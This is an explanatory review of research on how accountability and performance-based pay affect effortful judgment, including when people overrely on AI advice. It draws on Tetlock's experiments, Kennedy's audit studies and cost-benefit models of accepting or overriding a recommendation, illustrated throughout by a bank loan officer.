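# Accountability and financial incentives as drivers of effortful judgment

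## What accountability, pay and mental effort mean, and how they are measured

Accountability and financial incentives are two common ways of getting people to think harder about a decision. Accountability means telling people they may have to justify what they decide, and financial incentives mean paying them according to how well they decide. Psychologists, economists and accounting researchers have studied both for decades, mostly with people who worked the problem out for themselves. Many people now make decisions with a machine's recommendation, which they can simply accept.

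A loan officer at a bank receives an application that an AI system recommends approving. She can click "accept" in two seconds, or she can spend five minutes comparing the payslips with the stated income, reading the notes on a missed payment, and considering whether the applicant's situation has some feature that the system had no data on. The recommendation is usually right, so on most files the extra checking would change nothing. The bank wants her to do it on the files where it would make a difference. It could warn her that a senior colleague will ask her to explain some of her decisions, or it could pay her for each decision that turns out well.

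### Accountability

Researchers use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments to someone else, with consequences attached. In everyday speech the word often means blame after something has gone wrong. In *An accountability account*, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) describe an accountable person as one who expects an evaluation, has some audience in mind, thinks she might have to give an explanation, and believes that a reward or sanction depends on the result. The evaluation need never happen. A bank officer who wrongly believes that her manager reads every file is accountable in this sense. A strict audit that no officer has heard of does not make the bank's officers accountable. Responsibility is a looser idea, since a person can feel responsible when nobody else is watching.

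Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe accountability as a question of who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Experimenters change one of these elements and hold the rest fixed.

One part of accountability is whether people know what their audience thinks. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked participants for their opinions on capital punishment and three other disputed policies. Some participants heard that their answers would stay confidential. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The experimenters told them that this person was consistently liberal, that the person was consistently conservative, or nothing about the person's politics. People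 who know their audience's view can simply adopt it. A loan officer who knows that her manager dislikes lending to restaurants has little reason to study a restaurant's accounts. If she has no idea what the manager thinks, she has to guess at the objections, and she may start looking for flaws in her own reasoning before the manager can find them, which psychologists call preemptive self-criticism.

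Accountability also varies in its timing. Once people have taken a position, they may put effort into justifying it instead of testing it, which is called defensive bolstering. Experimenters create this situation in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some tell people only after a decision that they will have to justify it. Tetlock and colleagues told people before they chose a position that they would have to justify it in a conversation, and varied whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after committing to the position.

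Process accountability requires people to justify how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability requires them to answer for how it turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe pure forms of each, in which an evaluator of process has little regard for outcomes and an evaluator of outcomes has little regard for process. Under pure process accountability, a reviewer would ask a loan officer whether she verified the borrower's income and recorded her reasons, and would not hold a later default against her. Under pure outcome accountability, the reviewer would look at her default rate without asking how she worked. Most workplaces mix the two. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of finance firms that reward staff for high returns but also limit the risks they may take, so an employee can lose her job for making "too much money"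 by breaking the limits.

Even small differences in wording can matter. Patil and colleagues point out that "we ask that you explain" is a polite request, while "you will be required to explain" is a demand. Participants in two experiments on "accountability" may therefore have had rather different experiences.

### Pay that depends on performance

Performance-contingent pay is money that depends on how well a person does a task, as opposed to a flat fee for doing it at all. Tetlock and Mellers write the simplest version as a formula:

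w = s + b × y

Here w is the wage, s a fixed salary, y the amount of whatever the employer values, and b the bonus rate, or the extra pay per unit of y. Under a flat fee, b is zero. Suppose the bank pays the loan officer $4,000 a month plus $2 for every correct decision. If she gets 500 right in a month, she earns $5,000.

That is a piece rate, a fixed sum per correct answer. With a threshold bonus, the bank pays nothing extra until she reaches some standard, say 95% correct, and then pays a lump sum of $1,000. A penalty takes money away for each error. Experimenters also combine forms of pay. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, describe a memory experiment that paid some participants 10 cents for each correct item, plus a $5 prize for each of the five best performers.

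Each of these schemes sets the stakes of a single decision, which are the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. With the $2 piece rate, the stakes are $2. If the bank also deducts $2 for each error, they are $4. With a flat salary they are zero, however large the salary. With the threshold bonus, the stakes of one file depend on how many errors the officer has already made and how many files remain. Near the end of the month, a single file might determine whether she gets the $1,000, but if she has already made too many errors to reach 95%, the remaining files can't affect her bonus.

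Labels such as "high incentive" can be misleading across experiments. In their comparison of experiments, Camerer and Hogarth labeled payments high or low only relative to other payments in the same experiment, so the low payment in one could exceed the high payment in another.

Accountability and pay also overlap, because accountability involves consequences and those may be financial. According to Patil and colleagues, participants in several experiments on outcome accountability never met an evaluator face to face and simply received a bonus for good results. If those participants did not expect to explain themselves to anyone, it seems more accurate to call the treatment pay.

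### Mental effort and its measures

Cognitive effort is the mental work a person puts into a judgment. *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance* (Bonner and Sprinkle, 2002) divides effort into direction (what a person works on), duration (for how long), intensity (how hard) and strategy development (finding a better way to do the task in future). The loan officer might turn to the difficult files first, spend longer on each one, concentrate more while she reads, or take a morning to work out which documents tend to reveal a bad loan. No single instrument measures all four kinds of effort.

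Response time is the most common measure of mental effort and the easiest to collect. It can distinguish a two-second click from a five-minute review, but not five minutes of reading from one minute of reading and four of daydreaming. A slower officer is also not always more thorough, since an experienced one may find in a minute what a newcomer needs ten minutes to find. A log of the information opened gives more detail, such as whether the officer looked at the bank statements but skipped the employer's letter, though it does not show whether she understood what she opened. Some laboratories measure the pupil, which widens during mental work, though the changes can be as small as a few hundredths of a millimetre.

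Researchers can also ask people to write down their reasons and then score the text. Tetlock and colleagues scored it for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. The score reflects differentiation, which is the number of distinct considerations a person takes into account, and integration, which is the extent to which the person connects them. One participant called capital punishment barbaric and wondered why some people had trouble seeing this; that answer scored 1. Another felt that some crimes demand the ultimate penalty but worried about executing an innocent person. That answer scored 3 because it raised two considerations without connecting them. A participant whose answer scored 5 explained why victims and criminals see the matter differently, then supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes with no doubt about guilt. Two trained scorers rated the texts and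 agreed closely (a correlation of 0.87).

The scorers graded the structure of the reasoning, regardless of which side it favoured. This makes the measure fair across political opinions, but it also means that a high score does not show good judgment. A loan officer who wrote a balanced, carefully qualified paragraph in favour of lending to a fraudster could score higher than a colleague who wrote only "the payslip is forged". The colleague's answer would score 1, even though the forgery is reason enough to refuse the loan.

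Something similar holds for every measure of effort. Defensive bolstering can be hard work, and it would show up as long response times. Bonner and Sprinkle explain that effort spent on developing strategies tends to lower performance at first and raise it later. A short experiment could therefore detect only the initial drop. They also mention that researchers sometimes measure the intensity of effort by how well people do on timed tasks. This is reasonable where everyone agrees that effort improves performance, but it is circular if that is the question being tested, because the same score is then used for both effort and performance.

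### Relying on a machine's advice

When a machine gives advice, researchers can also measure reliance, which is how often a person adopts that advice. Reliance is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn against using one to measure the other, because people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

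Whether reliance is good depends on whether the advice is right. Suppose an AI system advises a loan officer to approve a loan. The advice is right if the borrower would repay and wrong if the borrower would default.

| | Officer follows the advice and lends | Officer rejects the advice and refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** (borrower would repay) | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: the bank loses a good customer |
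| **Advice wrong** (borrower would default) | Overreliance: the bank makes a bad loan | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance means following a machine's advice when it is wrong or when the person's own judgment would have been better. Underreliance means rejecting the advice when following it would have been better.

Simpler statistics, such as accuracy and agreement rates, obscure these differences. Suppose the system is right on 90 of 100 files. One officer accepts every recommendation and gets 90 right. A second officer catches five of the ten errors but also overturns five good recommendations, so she gets 90 right too. Their accuracy is identical, although the first officer overrelied on all ten wrong recommendations and the second on half of them. Their agreement rates differ, at 100% and 90%, but an agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the ten rejected recommendations were good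 or bad.

The table also doesn't separate the officer who checked from the one who clicked "accept" after two seconds, because both land in the "appropriate reliance" cell whenever the system happens to be right. Automation bias means using a machine's output in place of one's own checking, so that its errors and omissions pass through. A person can work this way for weeks without a visible mistake. For this reason, some researchers call reliance appropriate only if the person can tell right advice from wrong and acts on the difference. Raees and Papangelis adopt this stricter standard.

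To test whether a machine's advice changes people's decisions, experimenters usually ask for a decision first, then show the advice, then allow a change of mind. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence. It shows whether a person who ended up agreeing with the machine had agreed from the start or had switched, and whether the switch was from wrong to right or the reverse. The sequence is somewhat unrealistic, because in practice a loan officer, for example, sees the recommendation before forming her own view.

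### The three links

Accountability and pay each do what the bank wants only if they raise effort, the effort improves judgment, and the effect lasts. Bonner and Sprinkle describe the first two steps as the standard account of how incentives work, in which money increases effort and effort increases performance. The same steps apply to accountability. Any of the three steps can fail even if the other two succeed.

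The first fails if people do not respond, perhaps because they were already trying as hard as they cared to or because the stakes are too small to notice.

The second can fail in more ways. Camerer and Hogarth argue that effort improves performance only where a person's skills match the demands of the task. On a very easy file there is nothing left to improve, and on a file that calls for knowledge the officer lacks, another hour may not help. Large rewards can even cause choking, which means performing worse because the reward or the pressure is large. Pressure can also change which errors people make without making them any better at the job, a possibility Tetlock and Mellers raise about intelligence analysts. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants would default, and that the officer refuses 14 of those 20 along with 16 of the 80 sound applicants. Her manager then announces that she will answer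 for every default. She becomes stricter and refuses 18 of the 20, but also about 37 of the 80. She makes fewer bad loans but more mistakes overall (39, up from 22), and she is no better at telling the two kinds of applicant apart. The bank may still prefer this if a default costs it far more than a lost customer.

The third link covers two possibilities. The effect may fade while the pay or scrutiny continues, as people get used to it. Or it may vanish when the pay or scrutiny ends, and effort might then drop below its starting level if payment has caused crowding out, a loss of interest in the task for its own sake. Testing either possibility requires repeated decisions over a long period, but Raees and Papangelis found that research on AI advice has mostly measured one-off interactions. The loan officer, by contrast, sees recommendations from the same system every working day, and each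 one that proves right gives her a little more reason to skip the file.

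## Why pay or scrutiny should change how people think: the theories

The simplest theory of pay treats thinking like any other work. People dislike it, and they do more of it if someone pays them. Economists express this idea in agency theory, which deals with employers who cannot directly observe how well their employees work. In the version that Tetlock and Mellers present, an employee's output is

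y = a + e

where a is her effort and e is luck. Her wage is w = s + b × y, as before, and she wants to maximise that wage minus c(a), the unpleasantness of the effort. Each extra unit of effort earns her b on average, so she works harder until the next unit would cost her more than b. Under a flat salary, she does only as much as she enjoys. People who like their work have a lower c(a) and put in more effort for the same bonus. Luck matters too, because the more it affects results, the more she will prefer a fixed salary. A loan officer whose pay falls with every default is partly betting on the economy.

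The weak point is the first equation, in which every unit of effort yields a unit of output. Rereading a loan file may turn up a missed payment, or it may turn up nothing. In all four theories below, people weigh effort against what it brings them, but the theories differ on when effort leads to a better decision.

### Effort as labor, knowledge as capital

Camerer and Hogarth compare mental work to production in a factory, where effort is the labor and knowledge is the capital. By knowledge they mean mainly skills and procedures rather than facts (rules of thumb, formulas, an ability to concentrate). The task determines how much of each a good answer requires.

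Copying income figures from payslips into a form mostly takes attention, but judging whether a restaurant with seasonal income can repay a loan also takes some knowledge of restaurant accounts. A bonus can increase attention immediately, but Camerer and Hogarth point out that useful capital, such as this knowledge, builds up over days or years, while a typical experiment lasts one to three hours.

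Knowledge (capital) can also replace effort (labor). One example is the stagecoach problem, in which a traveller wants the cheapest route to a destination through a series of stops. If there are four stages with three possible stops at each, someone with no special method can add up the cost of all 81 routes. Someone who knows dynamic programming can work backwards from the destination, noting the cheapest way onward from each stop, and look at each of the 33 links only once. Both can get the right answer. A bonus may keep the first person from giving up partway through, but it will do little for the second, who would have got the right answer without it.

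Pay should help when a lack of effort is what limits performance. The person must already have the necessary knowledge, have been holding back some effort, and face a task on which more effort gives better answers. Camerer and Hogarth illustrate the last condition with the memory experiment mentioned earlier, by Libby and Lipe (1992), in which people studied 28 accounting controls. Those paid for each correct item worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee. When they had to recall the controls unaided, they remembered an average of 12.0, against 9.8 for the flat-fee group. When they only had to recognise the controls on a list, they averaged 16.3, against 15.8. Persistence helps people search their memory but makes less difference to recognition, because they mostly either recognise an item or don't.

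Knowledge can matter as much as money. Camerer and Hogarth cite an estimate by Smith and Walker (1993) that, in one kind of auction, a single session of experience brought bids about as close to the theoretical prediction as a tenfold increase in pay. But what people learn may not carry over to similar tasks. Kagel and Levin (1986) studied auctions in which the winner tends to be whoever has most overestimated the prize's value. With three bidders, people gradually learned to bid less to allow for this. With six bidders the danger is greater and they should have bid even less, but they raised their bids.

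Pay can even hurt performance if it makes people push harder with a method that doesn't suit the task. It won't help people already trying their best, as many volunteers in experiments probably are. These conditions would explain why the most common result in the 74 studies Camerer and Hogarth reviewed was no change in average performance.

The framework's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. If pay had no effect, perhaps the task was too easy, or the participants lacked the knowledge, or they were already motivated. To predict a result in advance, a researcher has to measure people's knowledge and effort separately from their performance, as Camerer and Hogarth urge economists to do.

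### Errors that effort can fix

Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, made a similar distinction for accountability, but between kinds of error, and she classified the errors in advance. She studied auditors, who check companies' accounts and regularly have to justify their work to others.

Kennedy distinguished strategic errors from data-related errors. Strategic errors come from a conscious trade-off between the effort of a judgment and its benefits, such as accuracy, speed and how easy the decision will be to justify. Accountability raises the benefits of effort, so it should reduce or remove these errors. Data-related errors come from how people use the information in front of them or in their memory, and a person can make them while trying hard. Accountability doesn't change what someone knows or remembers, so it should have little effect on data-related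 errors.

A loan officer might miss a discrepancy between two payslips because she skimmed them. If she expected her manager to ask about them, she might read more carefully and could catch it. She might also misjudge a type of applicant that the bank has always refused, because she has never seen whether such people repay. More thought wouldn't tell her whether they do, but better data would help.

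To test the distinction, Kennedy chose one bias of each kind. The strategic one was recency, the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence that came last. Two auditors may read the same facts about a company, one with the bad news last and the other with the good news last, and reach different conclusions. An auditor can correct for this by going back over the earlier evidence. The data-related bias was the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of disregarding what one already knows. An auditor who has heard that a company went bankrupt will find it hard to say how risky it looked beforehand, however hard she tries.

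Kennedy ran experiments with business students and professional auditors. Accountability eliminated recency among the students. The auditors showed no recency even without accountability. Accountability did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either group.

Kennedy predicted that the same treatment would succeed in one case and fail in another, which makes this a better test than just showing that accountability "works". But the evidence for the success comes entirely from the students, because the auditors had no recency effect to remove. Kennedy conjectured that auditors are so used to justifying their work that they carry the habit into an experiment. That would suggest accountability can have lasting effects, but under Camerer and Hogarth's framework, auditors may instead have simply learned how to weigh evidence.

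A later study, *Eliminating recency with self‐review* (Ashton and Kennedy, 2002), did find recency when staff auditors judged whether a company was a "going concern", meaning one likely to stay in business. So neither professional habit nor training reliably prevents it. A simple review of their own work eliminated the bias. This supports Kennedy's classification of recency, since people who can correct an error by checking their own work presumably had the knowledge they needed.

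### Thinking for an audience

In Kennedy's account, accountability makes effort more worthwhile, and people put that effort into accuracy. In Philip Tetlock's social contingency model, which he proposed in 1985, the effort may go elsewhere, because people who expect to justify themselves want the approval of a particular audience, and an accurate judgment is only one way to get it.

Tetlock and colleagues assume that people are "cognitive misers", who prefer to make up their minds quickly and easily, and use this assumption to explain when each of the responses described earlier will appear. Adopting the view of a known audience takes the least effort, because it saves the work of weighing the arguments. Tetlock called this the acceptability heuristic. People turn to preemptive self-criticism when they don't know what the audience thinks. Once people have committed themselves to a position,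 changing their minds would make them look weak, so they put most of their effort into defensive bolstering.

Suppose the manager who reviews the loan officer's decisions also chose the bank's AI system and often praises it. The model predicts that she will follow the system, because she knows that "I followed the system" will satisfy him. She should be more careful if she doesn't know the reviewer's opinion of the system. But if she has already clicked "accept" when she hears of the review, she will mostly prepare a defence of that decision, even for a neutral reviewer.

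People can mix these strategies, and they can avoid effortful thinking in other ways too. Tetlock and colleagues considered whether someone facing an unknown audience might move to the middle of the scale, where they are unlikely to disagree sharply with anyone. A loan officer could do this by approving every doubtful applicant for half the amount.

One result from their 1989 experiment doesn't fit the idea that conformity is a shortcut. People moved towards an audience's known views only if they had first had time to write down their thoughts. They may have been trying to see the issue as their listener saw it, and if so, conformity can take mental effort.

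Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that for accountability to help, people have to respect the audience, not know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He called this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". It's easy to arrange for an hour in a laboratory but seems much harder to keep up in an office, since a bank officer who answers to the same manager every month will sooner or later find out what that manager likes to hear. The model therefore gives a reason to expect the benefit of accountability to fade, even if the reviews continue, unless the bank keeps changing the reviewer.

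### The cost of overriding a machine

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Bansal and colleagues to analyse a case that none of these three theories specifically addresses, in which a person sees an AI's recommendation and can either accept it or solve the task independently. A right answer earns her a reward γ, and a wrong one brings a penalty β. Solving the task herself also reduces her payoff by λ, the value she puts on the time and mental effort, whether or not she gets it right.

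| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept the AI's advice** | γ | −β |
| **Solve the task herself** | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person is right if she solves the task. On average, accepting gives her

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

and solving gives her

P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

She accepts if the first amount is at least as large as the second. The −β appears in both and cancels. Dividing what remains by (γ + β) gives the rule:

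**Accept if P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)**

The stakes of the decision are γ + β. If judging for herself took no effort, the last term would be zero and she would accept the advice whenever the AI was at least as accurate as she was. Because it does take effort, she will also accept advice that is somewhat less accurate than her own judgment. The higher the stakes, the less accuracy she is willing to give up.

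Suppose she would be right 75% of the time on her own and the AI is right 70% of the time. A correct answer earns £0.06, the baseline reward in Holstein and colleagues' experiment, and there is no penalty for a wrong one. She would give up half a penny to avoid the effort of solving the task (this figure and the two probabilities are invented for illustration). The threshold for accepting the AI's advice is 0.75 − 0.005/0.06, or 0.667. The AI's 0.70 is above it, so she accepts advice that is worse than her own judgment. Tripling the reward raises the threshold to 0.722, which is above 0.70, so she solves the task herself.

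| Reward for a right answer | Average gain from accepting | Average gain from solving, after effort | Threshold for accepting | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.06 | £0.042 | £0.040 | 0.667 | Accept |
| £0.18 | £0.126 | £0.130 | 0.722 | Solve |

In this example, she switches once the stakes exceed £0.10, the point at which the value of her five-point advantage in accuracy equals the half-penny cost of effort. A reward of £0.06 with a penalty of £0.05 would also be enough, since only their sum matters.

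The rule requires a person to know how accurate she and the AI are on this particular task, and to act on that knowledge. Holstein and colleagues assume that the AI's stated confidence is accurate and that she trusts it. If she wrongly believes that the AI is right 80% of the time, she will accept its advice however high the reward. In Kennedy's terms, this is a data-related error, so more motivation won't correct it.

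People can also overrate themselves. Under the rule, a person should accept advice from an AI that is more accurate than she is, whatever the stakes, so higher pay should never cause underreliance. Yet Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment in which people paid for accuracy tended to abandon a simple formula they would have done better to follow.

A further assumption is that an error is equally bad for her however she makes it. This is probably untrue in many workplaces. Suppose her manager overlooks errors she makes by following the system but reprimands her for errors she makes by overriding it, and she would pay £0.02 to avoid a reprimand. Even at the tripled reward, solving is now worth £0.125 on average and accepting £0.126, so she goes back to accepting. This is one way to include Tetlock's known audience in the model, and it suggests that accountability could increase overreliance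 if the reviewer favours the system.

The choice between accepting and solving also leaves out checking the machine's answer, which people often do. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, include checking in their own cost-benefit account. They argue that overreliance is a choice, and that people engage when it seems worth the effort. Few people, for example, send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss.

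An AI system can make its answer easier to check by explaining it, but only if following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task. If the system answers a question about a passage, for example, its explanation may take as long to read as the passage. Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that explanations will reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow. In the example above, suppose that checking cost £0.002 and made her final answer right 80% of the time. At the original £0.06 reward, checking would be worth £0.046, more than either accepting or solving, so making checking easier would have the same effect as raising her pay.

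### Who gains when the person accepts

Holstein and colleagues call accepting worse advice overreliance and attribute it to misaligned incentives. The person has made no error. Over 100 tasks at the £0.06 reward, she earns £4.20 by accepting. Solving would earn her £4.50, or £4.00 after subtracting £0.50 for her effort, so accepting leaves her £0.20 better off.

Her employer gets 70 right answers instead of 75 and saves £0.30 in rewards. If a right answer is worth £0.08 to the employer, the net loss is £0.10. This is less than the worker gains, so insisting on more effort would be wasteful. If a right answer is worth £2, the employer loses £9.70 because the worker saved £0.50 of effort. Accepting still benefits her, but it leaves the two of them worse off in total. Lending decisions also affect the applicant. A sound borrower whom the system wrongly refuses may lose a house or a business,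 and neither the officer's pay nor the bank's profit fully reflects that loss.

Raising the stakes for the worker also costs the employer money. Tripling the reward raises its payment from £4.20 for 70 right answers to £13.50 for 75. Each of the five additional right answers costs £1.86, because the higher rate also applies to the 70 that would have been right anyway. A reward of £0.11 would have been enough to change her choice, at £0.81 for each additional right answer, but an employer would have to know her effort cost to set it. This is part of the appeal of rewarding independent work directly, as Holstein and colleagues propose.

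AI advice can thus make decisions worse while making the person who uses it better off. Without the AI, the worker in the example could guess between two answers, which would be worth £0.03 to her, or solve the task, which would be worth £0.04 after subtracting the value of her effort. She would solve it and be right 75% of the time. With the AI, she accepts its answer, and her accuracy falls to 70%. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a more general version of this problem, in which people see the advice and then decide how much effort to put into gathering information. There too, advice can make the final decision worse even though the person has made the best choice for herself, taking her effort into account.

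Researchers usually measure overreliance slightly differently. Raees and Papangelis, for example, count any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, whereas Holstein and colleagues' rule depends on who was more likely to be right beforehand. The officer in the earlier example accepted all 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. If she would have got only 75 files right by herself, accepting everything was a sound policy, and scoring the ten as overreliance would be unfair unless she had some way to identify them.

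The rule also considers one decision at a time, but repeatedly accepting recommendations may change the numbers in it. Camerer and Hogarth note that people sometimes have to give up performance now to acquire knowledge they can use later. An officer who accepts every recommendation gets no practice at solving the task, and Holstein and colleagues warn that expertise may erode. If this lack of practice contributes to a fall in her accuracy from 75% to 70%, she loses her advantage over the AI, and accepting becomes the right choice whatever the reward.

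### Where the predictions differ

The table applies each theory to the loan officer. Camerer and Hogarth wrote about pay, and Kennedy and Tetlock wrote about accountability, so some theories offer no specific prediction for some situations, which the table marks with a dash.

| Situation | Capital and labor | Strategic and data-related errors | Social contingency | Effort cost of overriding AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
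| She could judge the file well but is skimming it | Pay improves her judgment | Accountability improves her judgment | Accountability makes her more self-critical only if she has not yet decided and does not know the reviewer's view | Higher stakes make her solve it herself, provided she is more accurate than the AI |
| She lacks the knowledge or data the file requires | Pay does not help and may hurt | Accountability does not help | She may think in more complex ways, with no guarantee of accuracy | She accepts the advice at any stakes if the AI is more accurate |
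| The reviewer is known to favour the AI | — | — | She agrees with the AI | No change, unless errors from overriding cost her more than errors from following |
| She hears of the review after accepting the advice | — | — | She looks for reasons why accepting was right | No change, because she has already chosen |
| The AI is more accurate than she is, and her pay for accuracy rises | She may override it and do worse | — | — | She keeps accepting |

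## Laboratory experiments on having to justify a judgment

Philip Tetlock and his co-authors did much of the best-known laboratory work on accountability. They usually told some participants that their answers would stay anonymous and others that they would have to explain their answers to someone. They then compared the two groups' opinions, written reasons and, less often, accuracy.

### Known and unknown audiences

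In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock varied what people knew about the politics of the person they would have to answer to. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his early research, people who expected a liberal or a conservative moved their stated opinions towards that person's views, but their reasoning became no more complex. People who did not know the person's politics kept their own opinions and reasoned in more complex ways.

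All of these people were still free to choose a position. The 1989 experiment on capital punishment and three other policies also included people who had already committed themselves to one. Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups. Half wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating their opinions, and the other half did so afterwards. In the table, complexity and opinions are both scored from 1 to 7, and higher opinion scores are more liberal.

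| Expected listener | Complexity: thoughts first | Complexity: opinion first | Opinion: thoughts first | Opinion: opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who expected a listener with unknown views and had not yet committed themselves had the highest complexity score, 2.05, as the social contingency model predicts. Among people who had already stated an opinion, however, all three accountable groups scored below the 1.64 of those who expected no listener. People who expected no listener scored about the same whether or not they had already stated an opinion. Defensive bolstering appeared only when people had both taken a position and expected to defend it.

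These changes are small and near the bottom of the scale. Scorers gave a 2 when someone raised one consideration and only hinted at a second, for example by admitting some uncertainty. The typical accountable person therefore added a qualification to a fairly one-sided answer, and nobody in the experiment scored a 7.

A known audience did not always lead to one-sided thinking. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the share of each person's thoughts that fell on their dominant side. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, the share was 0.82 with no listener, 0.75 with an unknown listener and 0.74 with a conservative one. The participants were mostly liberal and listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, so a conservative listener disagreed with most of them. A loan officer whose reviewer usually disagrees with her may think of more objections to her own view, though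 she may also move towards the reviewer's view, as these participants moved towards the listener's.

The movement towards the listener's views probably reflected some real changes of mind and some changes only in the answers people gave. When the researchers statistically controlled for the thoughts people had written down, the movement shrank but did not disappear.

Accountable people felt more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but they reported having more fun (3.93 against 3.15). This is mildly encouraging for employers who want to keep staff engaged, but it comes from a single session, and people may enjoy discussing politics with a stranger more than reviewing loan files every month.

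### Before or after the evidence

Accountability might make people look more careful without changing how they think. They may just word their answers more cautiously. Experimenters can test for this by varying when people learn that they will have to justify their answers.

Suppose two loan officers read the same file. One learns before reading it that she will have to explain her assessment, and the other learns this after reading it but before writing anything. Both have the same reason to write cautiously, but only the first can read the file differently. Accountability should therefore change both officers' assessments in the same way if it affects only what people report, but change only the first officer's if it affects how people take in the evidence.

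Tetlock made this comparison in another experiment from 1983, in which 72 students acted as jurors in a murder case. The order of the evidence for and against the defendant varied, and the students spent two minutes thinking about the evidence before recalling it. Students who did not have to justify their verdicts gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, a bias called primacy. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) write in *Accountability* that accountability eliminated primacy and improved recall of the evidence. According to Psych Safety, people processed the evidence in this more open-minded way only if they knew before seeing it that they were accountable.

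The case had no correct verdict, so the experiment could show whether a bias disappeared but not whether people were right more often. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) used a task with correct answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 questions on a personality test and predicted the same people's answers to another 16. One group knew its predictions were anonymous. A second group learned before seeing the first 16 answers that it would have to justify its predictions, and a third learned this only afterward.

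The group that learned beforehand formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, predicted their answers more accurately and judged the accuracy of its predictions more realistically than either the anonymous group or the group that learned afterwards. Both accountable groups expected to justify the same predictions, so more cautious reporting can't explain the difference between them.

Tetlock and Kim's experiment is the clearest case in this early work of accountability raising effort and that effort improving judgment. Tetlock and Boettger report that the increase in complexity accounted statistically for the gains in both accuracy and confidence. Accountability may also have an effect that higher stakes do not. According to Tetlock and colleagues, accountability reduced overconfidence, while making a judgment more important to people has been found to increase it.

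Accountability does not always improve accuracy. In *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, Ruscio (2000) tested 112 people on the kind of predictions that clinicians make about patients. Accountability improved their confidence judgments in some conditions but had no relation to the accuracy of their predictions. A person can learn to doubt a prediction without being able to improve it, especially when the necessary information is missing.

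### When more thought makes a prediction worse

The biases that accountability reduced in these experiments all involve using too little information, so taking more into account helps. People with a primacy bias settle on an early impression and neglect later evidence. Overconfident people overlook reasons why they might be wrong. Tetlock found in 1985 that accountability also reduced overattribution, the tendency to explain someone's behavior by their character and neglect the pressures on them.

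Tetlock and Boettger wanted a task where considering more information would make judgments worse, so they chose one that produces the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken predictions that people would otherwise make with confidence. Earlier researchers had found that people expected very different grades from a student who studied 3 hours a week and one who studied 31. When the description also included an irrelevant detail, such as how many plants the student kept, people moved their predictions towards the average.

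In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, 160 undergraduates predicted the grade point average of a student named Robert after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. One group received no other information. A second also read irrelevant facts, such as that Robert played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, described himself as cheerful and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. A third received evidence for the opposite conclusion, for example that the hard-working Robert found his courses boring, and a fourth received further evidence for the same conclusion. In a second scenario, participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient named David was to be a child abuser.

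The researchers checked that the irrelevant facts were in fact irrelevant. At least 80% of a separate group of students had to rate each fact useless for the prediction. Another group confirmed that the facts were still useless in combination, and a third confirmed that they did not suggest an average student or patient.

Half of the participants knew that their answers were confidential. Before seeing any evidence, the others learned that a researcher would interview them on tape about the information they had used. The table shows how far the average prediction was from the midpoint, which was a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and 6 on an 11-point scale for David. A distance of 0.62 for Robert means a predicted grade average of about 3.62 if he studied a lot or 2.38 if he studied little.

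| Information given | Robert: confidential | Robert: accountable | David: confidential | David: accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Useful and irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Useful and contradictory facts | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| More facts for the same conclusion | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the distance by 45% for Robert and 38% for David when answers were confidential. When people were accountable, the reduction was 82% in both cases, so they barely distinguished a Robert who studied 31 hours a week from one who studied 3.

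Accountable people made more use of whatever they read, relevant or not. Their predictions were about as extreme as everyone else's when they had only useful facts, and more extreme when they had further evidence for the same conclusion. If they had just been trying to avoid an embarrassing prediction, they would have stayed near the midpoint whatever they had read.

The thoughts they wrote down suggest how this happened. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third thought that someone who played tennis must have plenty of energy, which would help him study. Each inference takes some effort, and a person who skimmed the description would probably not have made it. It also takes weight away from the one fact that does predict grades. If some of these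 inferences suggest higher grades and others lower ones, they pull the overall prediction towards the middle.

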